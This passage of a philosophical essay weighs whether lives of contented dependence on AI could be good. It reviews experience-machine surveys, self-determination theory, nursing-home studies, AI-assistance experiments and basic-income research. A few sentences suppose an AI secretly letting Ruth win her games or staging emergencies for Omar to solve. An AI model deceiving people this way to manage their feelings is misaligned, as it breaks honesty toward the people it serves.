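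Preference theorists can't dismiss meaning so easily, because many people want their lives to matter, not just to feel as if they do. Baumeister and colleagues found that parents who spent more time caring for their children reported more meaning but no more happiness. They infer that people pursue meaning even at the expense of happiness. If Omar wants to be useful, an AI that stages emergencies for him to solve doesn't give him what he wants, even if he never finds out. But Ruth's generation might not want this, in which case they lose nothing according to a preference theory.

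Meaning could also be valuable without being part of welfare. Metz thinks that events after people's deaths can affect how meaningful their lives were. Van Gogh's fame might have made his life more meaningful even if Bramble is right that it did him no good. A woman who dies rescuing a stranger may give her life meaning even though the rescue is terrible for her own welfare.

Suppose we keep the same welfare figures and score meaning separately, giving Ruth 20 units and the surgeon 90. Ruth is still better off, because on this view only welfare determines how well off she is. If everyone were like her, nobody would be worse off, but something would still have been lost, because each life would contain 70 fewer units of something valuable. Anyone who accepts this has given up premise 1 and is no longer a welfarist. To decide whether the future was worse overall, they would have to weigh 70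 units of meaning against 60 of welfare, and neither Wolf nor Metz says how to do that.

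## Experiments on the experience machine

The objections from achievement, autonomy and meaning all rely on judgments about imagined lives. The most famous example is life inside Robert Nozick's experience machine, a case that most philosophers thought for decades refuted hedonism. Since 2010, researchers have put different versions of the case to hundreds of people, and the answers depend heavily on how the case is described.

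### Nozick's argument

In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), Nozick imagines a machine that can give people any experience they desire. "Superduper neuropsychologists" stimulate a woman's brain so that she thinks and feels she is writing a great novel or making a friend, while she floats in a tank with electrodes attached to her head. She plugs in for life, but comes out briefly every two years to choose her next experiences from a large library. In the tank, she believes that everything is really happening. Other people can plug in too, so nobody needs her to stay out. Nozick asks, "Would you plug in?"

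He expected most readers to refuse, and suggested three reasons. People want to do things, and not just have the experience of doing them. They want to be a certain kind of person, and someone floating in a tank isn't any kind of person. They also want contact with a reality that human beings did not make. The usual argument against hedonism goes like this:

1. Most people would refuse to plug in, even though the machine would give them more pleasure.
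2. The best explanation is that something besides their experiences matters to them.
3. The best explanation of why it matters to them is that it is good for them.
4. So something besides experience is good for people, and hedonism is false.

Roger Crisp, himself a defender of hedonism, told the New Statesman (2025) that Nozick "apparently shows that hedonism is rubbish". Dan Weijers listed 28 philosophers who had written or implied that the thought experiment is a knockdown refutation. In a 2020 PhilPapers poll of professional philosophers, 77% of the 1,642 who answered leaned toward not entering the machine and 13% toward entering (*Survey Results*). PhilPapers' *Editors' thoughts* later raised the question of whether the poll should have asked if entering was rational.

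Refusing the machine doesn't show that someone thinks life in it would be worse for them, because people can refuse for reasons that have nothing to do with their own good. Some of the students Weijers surveyed wrote that they had responsibilities to others. A father who stays out for his daughter's sake may agree that he would be better off in the machine. Nozick tried to exclude such reasons by letting everyone plug in, but readers don't stop caring about their families when they imagine the case. Step 3 is doubtful even for people who are thinking only of themselves. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Experience Machine* points out, most people value wealth, but that doesn't mean those who don't are mistaken.

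Even if the experience machine argument works, it defeats only part of the welfarist case. It applies to any theory on which only experience matters, including hedonism and probably Heathwood's version of the preference theory. Standard preference theories seem to avoid the objection, because most people want to live in the real world and the machine would frustrate that desire. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini treat the thought experiment as a reason to prefer such theories to hedonism. But some people want to plug in, and a preference theorist has to say that the machine would be good for them. Bramble (2016), in *The Experience Machine*, also questions the usual view that the thought experiment is no problem for desire-based theories.

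### Leaving the machine

Most of the experiments concern step 2. If something other than a concern for reality explains why people refuse the machine, the argument fails at that step, before any claim about what is good for them.

Felipe De Brigard reversed the experience machine choice in *If You Like It, Does It Matter If It's Real?* (2010) by asking people whether they would leave a simulated life. In his scenario, a stranger tells you that there has been a mistake and your whole life so far has been a computer program, then asks whether you want to be unplugged. De Brigard gave versions of this to undergraduates who had never studied philosophy, with 24 students for each version. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 54% chose reality. That share was 13% when the real life was in a maximum-security prison and 50% when it was the life of a multimillionaire artist in Monaco.

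The prison result is weak evidence for hedonism, since someone who values reality highly could still prefer a pleasant illusion to a cell. The Monaco result is more surprising, because half the students preferred to stay as they were when they could have had both reality and great wealth. De Brigard concluded that people are reluctant to leave the life they have been experiencing, whether or not it is real. If so, most people refuse Nozick's offer because it would take them away from their present lives, and their refusal is poor evidence that they value reality.

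This reluctance is an example of status quo bias, a preference for one's present situation because it is the present one. Weijers cites experiments in which students were randomly given a mug or a chocolate bar and could swap it for the other. If they had gone by taste alone, about half should have swapped, but only about 10% did. He also cites a survey of electricity customers, some with reliable but expensive service and some with cheaper service that failed more often. About 60% of each group preferred the service they already had, and only 6% wanted the other group's. *Revisiting the status quo bias* (Xiao, Piara and colleagues, 2021) repeated four of the original experiments on the bias with American participants and found it in decisions about budgets, investments and college jobs, but not clearly in a choice of car color.

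Status quo bias is real, but De Brigard's evidence that it explains reactions to the experience machine is weak. With 24 people in a group, a result of 50% has a margin of error of about 20 percentage points either way. His scenarios also make the machine the status quo, so any bias favors staying in it. We therefore have reason to distrust answers to both his scenarios and the original thought experiment, but the results don't show what people would choose if they had no present life to protect.

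The philosopher Basil Smith further objected that De Brigard's students would have to leave everyone they knew, and that wanting to keep one's relationships can be a good reason for staying. This is a fair point, but it doesn't restore Nozick's argument, because attachment to friends who exist only as part of the program can't be a desire for contact with reality.

### A stranger named Boris

Weijers tried to remove the bias instead of reversing it. For *Nozick's experience machine is dead, long live the experience machine!* (2013), he surveyed four classes of first-year philosophy and marketing students in August 2012, giving each student one of seven scenarios. Of the 79 who read Nozick's own version, 66 said they would stay in reality, so about 16% accepted the machine.

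Of the other scenarios, one still asked about the student's own life but removed some distracting details. Others asked what a friend, a cousin or a stranger named Boris should do, since people may judge more coolly when the choice isn't about their own life. In the last scenario, Boris had no status quo to keep, because he had spent half his life in reality and half in a machine, without ever noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences were in the machine. He had to choose one or the other for good, and he wouldn't remember choosing. Weijers asked what would be best for Boris himself, ignoring everyone else. This wording is better than "Would you plug in?" because it asks directly about welfare.

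In this version, 54.5% of about 80 respondents chose the machine. A majority that small could easily be due to chance, but the rise from 16% is far too large for that. Weijers claimed only that the scenario gives no strong evidence for or against hedonism.

It is harder to say how much of the rise comes from status quo bias. In an earlier version of the experiment, which Weijers ran in 2011, 48% of 93 students chose the machine for a stranger with an ordinary life, and 60% of 124 chose it for a stranger who had already spent half his life in it. That difference of 12 points is much smaller than the total rise of more than 38. Choosing for a stranger may have reduced the bias too, but people may also care less about a stranger losing touch with reality than about losing touch with it themselves.

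The description of autonomy also differed between the two runs. Students in 2011 read that people in the machine still made autonomous decisions, while students in 2012 read that these decisions only felt autonomous. The share choosing the machine fell from 60% to 54.5%, a drop small enough to be chance. If Boris's control over his own life was important to the students, the share should probably have fallen further, though samples of this size could miss a moderate effect.

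### When both lives are equally happy

Rowland (2017), in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, argues that these findings do not rescue hedonism. Boris would enjoy himself far more in the machine, so people who chose it for him may still have thought that reality was good for him. They may only have thought that the extra pleasure was worth more. With invented numbers, their reasoning might look like this:

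| Boris's options | Pleasure | Value of living in reality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weijers: machine | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Weijers: reality | 50 | 20 | 70 |
| Rowland: machine | 50 | 0 | 50 |
| Rowland: reality | 50 | 20 | 70 |

A person with these values would choose the machine in Weijers's scenario without being a hedonist. De Brigard's results fit this pattern, since many more people chose to leave the machine for a life in Monaco than for one in prison.

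To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be exactly as happy in either life, and gave it to 81 people recruited online. This time 73 (90%) said he should choose reality. Of the eight who chose the machine, seven gave explanations showing they had ticked the wrong box or believed the machine would be safer or more pleasant. Boris had again spent half his life in each place, so status quo bias can't easily explain the result.

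A hedonist should say that the two lives are equally good, but Rowland didn't offer that answer. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes this as a mistake that severely undermines the study. Rowland replies that respondents who thought it made no difference should have split about evenly between the boxes, and that only one of the 73 mentioned being indifferent. In most of the written explanations, respondents described reality as mattering in itself. The missing option was a flaw, but it is hard to see how it could have produced a result of 73 to 8.

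Weijers and Nicholls (2018), in *Freebie Problem*, and Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, argue that nobody should be completely certain that hedonism is true. Suppose a hedonist thinks there is a 1% chance that it is false and that living in reality is worth 20 units. If both lives are equally pleasant, Boris loses nothing by living in reality and gains 0.2 units on average. Even a convinced hedonist should therefore choose reality, so we can't tell from the choice who is a hedonist.

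This is a good reason not to treat the 90% as a count of people who reject hedonism. But few online respondents are likely to have hedged between theories of welfare in this way, and most didn't write that they had. De Lazari-Radek and Singer suspect that moral judgments interfere with such comparisons, since a person can do some good in the real world but not in a tank. Rowland told respondents to ignore the effects on others, but some may have been unable to.

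Of these experiments, Rowland's still provides the best evidence against hedonism. It suggests that most people think reality is worth something to the person living in it. The other results suggest that many of them would give it up for enough pleasure.

### Pills and friends

Other researchers have tried to find out which features of the machine put people off. Hindriks and Douven (2018) replaced it with a pill that produces pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, but it also lets people see the world as it is and talk to their real friends, though their feelings may no longer suit what is happening to them. People may therefore prefer the pill because they dislike strange technology, or because they care more about perceiving the world correctly than about having fitting emotions.

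In *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) followed up Smith's point about relationships with a survey. He asked 140 Americans to imagine being offered a permanent place in a machine, where they would meet enhanced versions of their favorite people but nobody real. Of these, 42% said that accepting would be best for them. He asked another 101 people to suppose also that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own, so refusing would not preserve real contact with them. In this group, acceptance was 68%.

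Many people who choose reality seem to do so because of the particular people in it. This supports Smith's view that part of the apparent bias is a reasonable attachment. It is also a problem for hedonists, because the machine would have supplied a better experience of those friendships, and many people still wanted the friends themselves. Weijers asked respondents what was best for them, so concern for other people's feelings can explain at most part of this preference.

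He also found that people who had felt depressed in the past week, or who were interested in virtual reality, were more willing to plug in, while people who were flourishing were less willing. He tested many traits without correcting for the number of tests, so these results are only leads for further study.

### What such surveys can show

The results vary widely even when the choice is nearly the same.

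| Study | Choice | Chose the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Weijers, 2012 survey | plug in, Nozick's wording | 16% |
| Hindriks and Douven | plug in, short version | 29% |
| Weijers, 2018 | plug in, new wording | 42% |
| Weijers, 2018 | plug in after family and friends have | 68% |
| De Brigard | stay, with nothing known about real life | 46% |
| De Brigard | stay, with a rich life waiting in Monaco | 50% |
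| De Brigard | stay, with a prison cell waiting | 87% |
| Weijers, 2012 survey | for a stranger with no status quo | 54.5% |
| Rowland | for a stranger who would be equally happy either way | 10% |

The first three rows concern people deciding whether to leave an ordinary life for a more enjoyable machine, but the answers range from 16% to 42%. The respondents and the details differed. In 2018, for example, Weijers promised freedom from illness and disability. The 26-point spread is as large as the effect he attributed to losing one's friends, so comparisons between studies are risky. Differences between groups that the same researcher surveyed in the same way are more reliable.

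Many respondents also fail to imagine the case as described. Among the students who refused Nozick's offer, Weijers judged that 34% had rejected one of its conditions, for instance by worrying that the machine would break down. Without those students, about 44 of the remaining 57 (77%) still refused. So such mistakes don't explain why most students refused, although some other bias might. Weijers also suspected that students who called the machine scary or unnatural were overreacting. That seems unfair, since the machine's artificiality was one of Nozick's own reasons for refusing it.

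Philosophers' training gives us little reason to trust the answers of the 77% in the PhilPapers poll more than anyone else's. In a 2018 study described by the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Guido Löhr gave several versions of the case to philosophers and laypeople. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople had imagined the case incorrectly in some way. The philosophers were only slightly more consistent than the laypeople from one version to the next.

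Smith doubts that any survey could settle the matter, because answering a questionnaire is very different from deciding whether to spend the rest of one's life in a real machine. He would be right if we wanted to predict how many people would plug in. But the argument against hedonism needs a considered judgment about which life is better. Fear could easily distort that judgment in someone facing a real machine, so a calm survey respondent may be a better source.

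In *Reality Doesn't Matter*, De Brigard (2025) adds risk aversion to the possible reasons people refuse the machine, while Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini (2025) still use it to argue against hedonism. Critics of the thought experiment have shown that the refusals Nozick expected are weak evidence on their own, but they haven't explained why so many people prefer reality when choosing it would give them no less pleasure.

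### From the tank to contented dependence

Unlike someone in the experience machine, Ruth has real friends, walks in real hills and knows that AI runs her world. Two of Nozick's three reasons for refusing the machine therefore have little force against her life, and only the first, that people want to do things themselves, clearly applies. Weijers's 2018 results also suggest that keeping her real friends removes much of what people dislike about the machine. Someone could therefore refuse the machine and still think that Ruth has lost nothing important.

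Parts of a contented, dependent life could be more like the experience machine, for instance if an AI secretly let Ruth win her games. Rowland's respondents would presumably say that this life is worse for her than an equally happy one without the deception. Many of Weijers's respondents might accept the deception if it made her much happier.

Nozick also imagined a "result machine", which produces in the world any result a person would have produced by acting. This is closer to what AI does in Ruth's world, where it really grows the food and cures the sick. Nozick found such machines disturbing because they would live people's lives for them. None of the experiments described here included a result machine, so we can't infer from them whether other people share his reaction or whether it depends on the status quo.

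Status quo bias is also relevant to choices that don't involve an experience machine. Most Americans in the Blue Rose poll rejected a world run by superintelligent AI, but they were comparing it with the world they live in. The philosophers Nick Bostrom and Toby Ord have proposed a "reversal test" for such cases, in which we ask people who object to a change in one direction whether they would welcome a change in the other. Most people who don't want to depend more on machines don't want to depend less on them either, if that means giving up antibiotics and electricity. Today's level of dependence may be about right, but people who think so should be able to say why.

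Status quo bias would incline anyone born into contented dependence to stay, though some of their reluctance to leave would be reasonable. Xiao and colleagues note that people often keep what they have because switching is difficult or its results are uncertain, and a society that had forgotten medicine would have strong reasons to worry about both. Its people could be right to stay even if becoming dependent had been a mistake.

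Researchers could run a fairer survey by borrowing from Weijers and asking about a stranger who has spent half his life in each kind of society and remembers neither. Ideally, half the respondents would also have grown up in each kind, but for now researchers can ask only people who grew up in ours.

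## Experiments on the need for competence and control

The experience machine surveys show which lives people think are better, but not how people would feel living them. Premise 3 of the welfarist case, that people in contented dependence have at least as much welfare as people in the baseline, depends partly on how they would feel. Psychologists have studied a similar question by giving people control or help, sometimes taking it away, and measuring the effects. If people can't stay happy without competence and control, contented dependence may be impossible, even if hedonists are right about what welfare is.

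### Three basic needs

Self-determination theory, which the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan began developing in the 1970s, provides the most detailed reason to expect this. In *The "What" and "Why" of Goal Pursuits* (2000), they argue that people have three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly and endorsing what they are doing), competence (feeling effective), and relatedness (feeling close to others who care about them). They compare these needs to nutrients. Someone who gets no vitamin C will become ill even if she has never heard of it, and on their theory, someone whose psychological needs go unmet will do badly in any culture, even one that taught her not to mind.

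Ruth's friends presumably meet her need for relatedness. She may have enough autonomy too, because autonomy in this sense doesn't require independence. A patient who gladly follows her doctor's advice is acting autonomously. Philosophers who treat autonomy as a moral value often require more. Ruth's need for competence is most obviously at risk, since nothing important depends on what she can do.

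Researchers usually measure the needs with questionnaires. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2015), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, surveyed 1,051 young people in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, using 24 statements on matters such as feeling capable or excluded. Satisfaction of each need predicted higher well-being, and frustration of each predicted more symptoms of ill-being, to a similar degree in all four countries. The links were about as strong among people who had little desire to have the needs met. If these links are causal, Ruth could suffer from a lack of competence even though she stopped wanting a surgeon's skill before she was twelve.

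A meta-analysis by Yu, Levesque-Bristol and Maeda (2018) combined 36 samples from the United States and East Asia, with almost 13,000 people. Autonomy had an average correlation of 0.46 with subjective well-being, which did not differ significantly between the two regions. This correlation accounts for about 21% of the variation in well-being.

These findings are correlational. Cheerful people may feel more capable because they are cheerful, and a question about feeling effective is similar to a question about feeling good. Every country in these studies also relies on its people's skills. The results support the claim that the needs are common to existing cultures, but they can't show how people would feel in a society where nobody had to be good at anything.

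### Control in nursing homes

Nursing homes come closer to contented dependence, because staff feed, house and protect the residents. In *The effects of choice and enhanced personal responsibility for the aged* (1976), the psychologists Ellen Langer and Judith Rodin suggested that many residents were in poor condition partly because they had almost no decisions to make.

Langer and Rodin ran an experiment in a nursing home in Hamden, Connecticut. The administrator told residents on one floor that they were responsible for themselves, let them make choices such as which night to watch a film, and gave them each a plant to look after. She told residents on another floor that the staff were responsible for them, and nurses watered their plants. The World Database of Happiness entry *Study Langer & Rodin (1976)* reports that three weeks later, average happiness had risen by 0.34 points among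 the residents given more responsibility and fallen by 0.15 among the others, on a scale converted to 0–10. The residents with more responsibility had also become more alert and active.

Rodin and Langer found 18 months later that 7 of the 47 residents in the responsibility group had died, against 13 of 44 in the comparison group. Harvard Magazine's *Mindfulness* (2010) presents this as evidence that caring for a plant and making a few decisions helped people live longer. But Rodin and Langer had published a correction in 1978 because they miscalculated the statistical test. By the corrected test, a gap that large would arise by chance about one time in eleven.

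The happiness result is not very secure either. It comes from only 45 people, and the database gives a non-response rate of 51%. Langer and Rodin also assigned the treatments by floor, and they compared only two floors. A kinder nurse or an outbreak of flu on either floor could have produced the difference. A later experiment, *Effects of a Control-Relevant Intervention on Nursing Home Residents' Perceived Competence*, used a similar message about control and found benefits for perceived competence and self-esteem, but it had only 14 residents in each group.

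Richard Schulz ran a better-designed experiment, also in 1976, with 40 residents of a retirement home. Students visited three groups of ten residents over about two months. The first group decided when the visits would happen and how long they would last. The second had a similar pattern of visits, which they knew in advance but could not change. Students visited the third group unannounced, and a fourth group had no visits. The first two groups ended up happier, healthier and more active than the other two. Schulz detected no added benefit from control, though with only ten residents per group he could easily have missed a moderate effect. If predictability is what helps, reliable AI could provide it.

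Schulz and Barbara Hanusa checked on the residents two, two and a half, and three and a half years later and found that the benefits had disappeared. The two groups that had gained most from the visits had declined sharply after the study ended, while the other two stayed roughly stable. Langer and Rodin's residents, by contrast, could keep making decisions after the researchers left.

These experiments may show that people suffer when they lose something they have come to rely on. That would make the change to contented dependence hard on Omar, who once had skilled work that other people needed, but it wouldn't show that Ruth is missing anything. All the residents had run their own lives for decades, so the researchers were restoring some of what the residents had lost. Nobody has tried the same thing with people who never ran their own lives.

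### What happens after AI helps

Experiments on AI and motivation have much larger samples, but they are very short. *Human-generative AI collaboration enhances task performance but undermines human's intrinsic motivation* (Wu et al., 2025) reports four online experiments with 3,562 people, who did tasks such as brainstorming and drafting emails. People who worked with AI did better work, but the improvement did not carry over when they then did a different task alone. Their intrinsic motivation (interest in the task for its own sake) fell by about 11% on average, and their boredom rose by about 20%. People who had worked alone both times changed much less.

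Wu and colleagues' participants found unaided work duller just after AI had made a different task easy. This seems to count against the welfarist case only if people still do some things without AI, and defenders of that case often say that people could still enjoy climbing, chess or baking unaided. If the effect lasts, people might enjoy these activities less because AI does everything else for them.

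*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* tested whether people keep trying after they lose AI help. In three randomized experiments, some participants worked on a set of problems with an AI assistant that would give them the answers if asked. After 10 to 15 minutes, the researchers removed the assistant without warning and gave everyone three more problems.

| Experiment | Solved, after AI help | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI help | Skipped, never had AI |
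|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, repeated with a pretest | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading comprehension | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. It excluded people who solved too few practice problems, but weak participants with AI could pass by copying its answers. The second experiment fixed this by testing everyone beforehand. The gap in problems solved shrank to six percentage points, and the difference in problems skipped was small enough to be chance. People who said they had used the AI for answers went on to solve 65% of the problems, while those who said they had used it for hints solved 76%, almost the same as people without AI. Participants chose how to use the AI, so the two groups may have differed in other ways.

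People who skip a problem also aren't necessarily unhappy. Pay didn't depend on correct answers, and someone who has just watched a machine do fractions instantly may reasonably decide not to bother. The researchers suggest a more worrying explanation, that AI changes people's sense of how long a task should take. Unaided work then feels harder, so they ask for help more often, which makes it feel harder still. Similarly, one programming student interviewed for *Why Put in This Much Effort?* (2026) knew that working independently would build more competence but felt too dependent on AI to do it. Several others said they felt less accomplished when AI had helped.

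In *Made in the Image of the Creator?*, Carson, Hanel and Van Tilburg (2026) measured enjoyment more directly. They asked 201 Americans and 250 Britons to recall one creative work they had made alone and one they had made with AI. On seven-point scales, positive feeling averaged about 5.5 for the solo work and 4.6 for the AI-assisted work in both countries. Intrinsic motivation averaged 4.9 for the solo work and 4.1 for the AI-assisted work in the American study, and 4.8 and 4.2 in the British one. People also felt more guilt about using AI, though not much.

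These differences are fairly large, but Carson and colleagues didn't assign anyone to use AI. People may use it for projects they already care less about, and they may remember their own work more fondly. *If ChatGPT can do it, where is my creativity?* (Mei, Brewis and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that AI improved creative writing but made the experience of writing worse. Some of the discomfort may come from current attitudes. Ruth's generation would have no reason to feel guilty about using AI if everyone had always done so.

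### Machines at work

Workplace research suggests that the effects depend on what machines leave for people to do. *Robots, meaning, and self-determination* (Nikolova, Cnossen and Nikolaev, 2024) compared 14 industries in 20 European countries and estimated that doubling the use of robots reduces workers' sense of autonomy by about 1% and the meaning they find in their work by slightly less, with no clear effect on competence. These effects are small and concern people who still had jobs.

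*The New Social Image* (2026) reports an experiment with 49 people that varied how competent and how proactive an AI was. Participants rated their own autonomy between 3.7 and 3.8 on average in three of the four combinations, but only 2.4 when the AI was both more competent and more proactive. So a very capable AI may do little harm to people's sense of autonomy if it waits for them to ask. *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* similarly warns that writers can be less satisfied, and produce worse work, if they have only a passive role in the early creative stages.

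AI can also help people meet these needs. *Effects of generative artificial intelligence on students' learning motivation*, a meta-analysis, describes an eight-week program in which AI tools gave Chinese university students a greater sense of control over learning a language and made them less anxious. *Human-AI Programming Role Optimization* (2025) concludes that AI both supports and undermines programmers' needs. It lets them work at a higher level, but one programmer admitted to becoming "lazier and dependent". In such studies, people were usually still trying to learn or make something, so the results are more encouraging for a society that uses AI to help people learn than for one that has AI do things for them.

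### A model in which more help makes people worse off

Short experiments can't show how loss of skill builds up over a lifetime, but a mathematical model can show what follows from certain assumptions. In *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes*, Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong (2026) assume that output depends on a person's effort, skill and help from AI. Effort is costly, so people make less of it when AI helps more. But they gain skill through effort, and skill fades over time, so more help eventually leaves fewer people highly skilled. Welfare in the model is output minus the cost of effort.

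Suppose, with invented numbers, that skill, effort and AI help add up to a single total. Each of the first five units in the total produces 2 units of output, and each further unit produces 0.5. Each unit of effort is a burden equal to losing 1 unit of output. Highly skilled people have 8 units of skill, and everyone else has none. With 4 units of AI help, an unskilled person makes one unit of effort, which is enough to keep half the population highly skilled in the long run. With 5 or more units of AI help, nobody makes any effort, and only a tenth are highly skilled.

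| | 4 units of AI help | 5 units | 15 units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of an unskilled person | 9 | 10 | 15 |
| Welfare of a highly skilled person | 13.5 | 14 | 19 |
| Share who are highly skilled | 50% | 10% | 10% |
| Average welfare | 11.25 | 10.4 | 15.4 |

When help increases from 4 to 5 units, skilled and unskilled people both do better, but average welfare falls because far fewer people are skilled. Aouad and colleagues prove that this can happen, but only if effort matters enough for learning and skills fade at an intermediate rate.

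The last column is the most relevant to contented dependence. Once nobody makes any effort, AI has none left to displace, and further help can only raise welfare. So the model is a reason to worry about partial dependence, when AI is good enough that people stop practicing but not good enough to replace what they could have done. Humanity might have to pass through that stage, and it could be unpleasant.

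The model also treats effort only as a burden. It leaves out the enjoyment that a surgeon, for example, may get from operating. If self-determination theory is right, most people enjoy effort in this way. Including that enjoyment would make full dependence look worse.

### Whether people could stay content

If the three needs are universal and AI leaves people with nothing to be good at, people will probably become restless or depressed, however well AI looks after them. Ruth would then be an unrealistic example and premise 3 would fail, though hedonism could still be true.

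The evidence moderately supports the idea that people enjoy being effective and that passive help can reduce their enjoyment. There is much weaker support for the idea that nobody could be content in lasting dependence. The AI experiments lasted minutes, and the nursing-home treatments lasted weeks or months. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* leaves open whether the effects grow or fade with daily use, and whether they last even a few hours. People might become more and more passive, or they might get used to AI and find other things to be good at. The participants had also grown up in societies where adults praise children for doing things themselves, so the experiments may partly have measured a learned attitude.

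A welfarist can also reply that games and other chosen challenges could meet the need for competence. In *The Motivational Pull of Video Games* (2006), Ryan, Rigby and Przybylski found that players enjoyed games more, and tended to feel better afterwards, when the games gave them a sense of autonomy and competence. An AI could help Ruth feel competent by refusing to finish her crosswords. Laukkonen and colleagues distinguish guidance that users have authorized from guidance imposed on them. If Ruth asked the AI to hold back, its refusals would support her autonomy too.

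This reply is plausible, but an AI whose makers wanted high satisfaction ratings might never refuse Ruth anything. The questionnaires about needs might not reveal this, because they measure only whether people feel competent, and she would feel competent even if the AI secretly let her win.

If chosen challenges weren't enough, AI might change the needs themselves, through drugs or genetic engineering. Deci and Ryan think the needs are part of human nature, but evolution produced human nature, and technology might alter it. A person with no need for competence could be cheerful in complete idleness. A hedonist has no objection in principle, provided that person enjoys life as much as other people do. But anyone who relies on this reply concedes that people as they are now could not be content with such a life.

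## Well-being of people who do not have to provide for themselves

The experiments on AI assistance lasted minutes, but some people go for years without earning a living. Lottery winners, pensioners, the long-term unemployed and refugees live partly or wholly on money and food they did not work for, and researchers have asked thousands of them how they feel. If these groups were reliably miserable, it would be hard to believe that people in contented dependence would do as well as premise 3 requires.

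### Money without work

In autumn 2016, the economists Erik Lindqvist, Robert Östling and David Cesarini surveyed 3,334 Swedes who had taken part in one of two lotteries between 1994 and 2011. Just over 400 had won at least 1.5 million kronor, roughly $230,000 in 2011. The winners were random, so comparing the big winners with everyone else comes close to an experiment. According to Stockholm University's *A large lottery win makes us more content with life*, the big winners were more satisfied with their lives, and still were over a decade after winning. They rated themselves slightly happier too, but that difference was small enough to be due to chance.

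Lindqvist thinks people's happiness ratings mostly reflect how they feel at the moment, while satisfaction may depend on having what they think they can demand of life. If so, a hedonist would say the winners gained little. But the survey asked how happy people were "all in all", not how they felt at the moment, and with only 400 large winners it could easily have missed a small rise. There is no sign that the money hurt them. Many winners cut their working hours, which the researchers suggest is one reason they were more satisfied.

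A recent American trial was less encouraging. Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues (2024), in *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income*, followed 3,000 low-income people in Texas and Illinois who were 21 to 40 when they joined. From November 2020 to October 2023, two charities gave $1,000 a month to 1,000 of them, chosen at random, and $50 a month to the rest. OpenAI supplied $24 million of the nearly $40 million in payments, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*, and the project grew out of Sam Altman's view that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work.

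The people who got $1,000 were 3.9 percentage points less likely to have a job, and on average they worked one to two hours less a week. OpenResearch's *Key Findings* reports that single parents cut back more, by 2.8 hours. Participants used a phone app to record what they did on one weekday and one weekend day each month. Recipients spent most of their extra time on leisure, a little on travel, and hardly any on childcare, exercise or self-improvement. Their life satisfaction and balance of good and bad feelings improved in the first year, then fell back to the level of the comparison group.

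Other American trials have paid less. Baby's First Years gives 400 low-income mothers $333 a month, and its evaluators found no effect on whether they worked. The Compton Pledge paid 695 households about $450 a month for two years, and their other income fell moderately.

The gain may have lasted in Sweden and faded in America because the Swedes received more money and it lasted longer. A large Swedish prize was worth at least six times the $36,000 each American received, and most winners still had a good part of it ten years later. The Americans spent nearly everything as it came, and they knew when the payments would stop. Contented dependence would be permanent, so in this respect it is more like the lottery. But neither study shows how people feel when they stop working altogether. A thousand dollars a month is not enough to live on, and Vivalt and colleagues mention that the recipients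 seemed to value work more than the comparison group.

### Out of work and having a good day

Losing a job usually makes people less satisfied with their lives. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2011) reviews earlier research and reports that people stay dissatisfied for as long as they are unemployed, and that the lost income explains only part of this. People adapt better to the death of a spouse than to unemployment. Even those who find another job tend to remain less satisfied, apparently because they fear losing that one too.

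Yet unemployed people may feel no worse from hour to hour. For *Dissatisfied with Life, but Having a Good Day* (2009), Knabe, Rätzel and colleagues interviewed 366 full-time employees and 348 long-term unemployed people in Berlin and Magdeburg. Each person listed everything they had done the day before and rated from 0 to 10 how strongly they had felt four pleasant and four unpleasant emotions during each activity. The researchers subtracted the average unpleasant rating from the average pleasant one and weighted each activity by how long it lasted.

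| | Employed | Long-term unemployed |
|---|---|---|
| Life satisfaction (0–10) | 7.1 | 4.6 |
| Average mood over the day | 4.23 | 4.24 |
| Share of the day when the strongest feeling was a bad one | 15% | 17% |
| Time spent socializing | 53 minutes | 1 hour 42 minutes |
| Time spent watching television | 1 hour 38 minutes | 2 hours 37 minutes |
| Monthly household income | €2,974 | €888 |

The unemployed enjoyed most activities less than employees did. If the employees had kept their schedules but felt as the unemployed did during activities outside work, their average mood would have fallen from 4.23 to 3.78. The unemployed made up the difference because they had more time for things people like and spent none of it at work, which employees rated among the least pleasant parts of their day. On Sundays, when most employees were also free, they felt better than the unemployed. Hoang and Knabe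 used British diaries from 2014 and 2015 in *Time use, unemployment, and well-being* and found that the unemployed enjoyed their days more on average than employees did, though they were also much less satisfied with their lives.

Unlike Ruth's neighbor Paul, who rates his life highly although his days are flat, these unemployed people are dissatisfied with their lives although their days are pleasant. A hedonist would conclude that unemployment has harmed them very little, though perhaps slightly. They slept almost an hour longer than the employees, so if sleep counts as zero pleasure, they had about 5% less pleasure in total. A preference theorist would worry more, because their dissatisfaction suggests that they badly want something they don't have. The sample may also make unemployment look better than it is, because only about 15% of the unemployed people whom the interviewers approached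 took part, and the unhappiest may have refused.

The implications for contented dependence rest largely on why the unemployed enjoyed their leisure less. If they were short of money or ashamed of having no job, AI could remove both causes, and people might then feel better than employees do now. If leisure is less enjoyable without work to rest from, the problem would remain.

### What a job supplies besides pay

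The social psychologist Marie Jahoda gave the best-known explanation of why unemployment hurts people beyond the loss of income. In the early 1930s, she, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel studied Marienthal, an Austrian village where a textile factory had closed and most families had lost their work. The villagers had far more free time but borrowed fewer library books. One woman said she longed to be back at the factory, and "not only for the money", because she hardly felt alive shut up at home.

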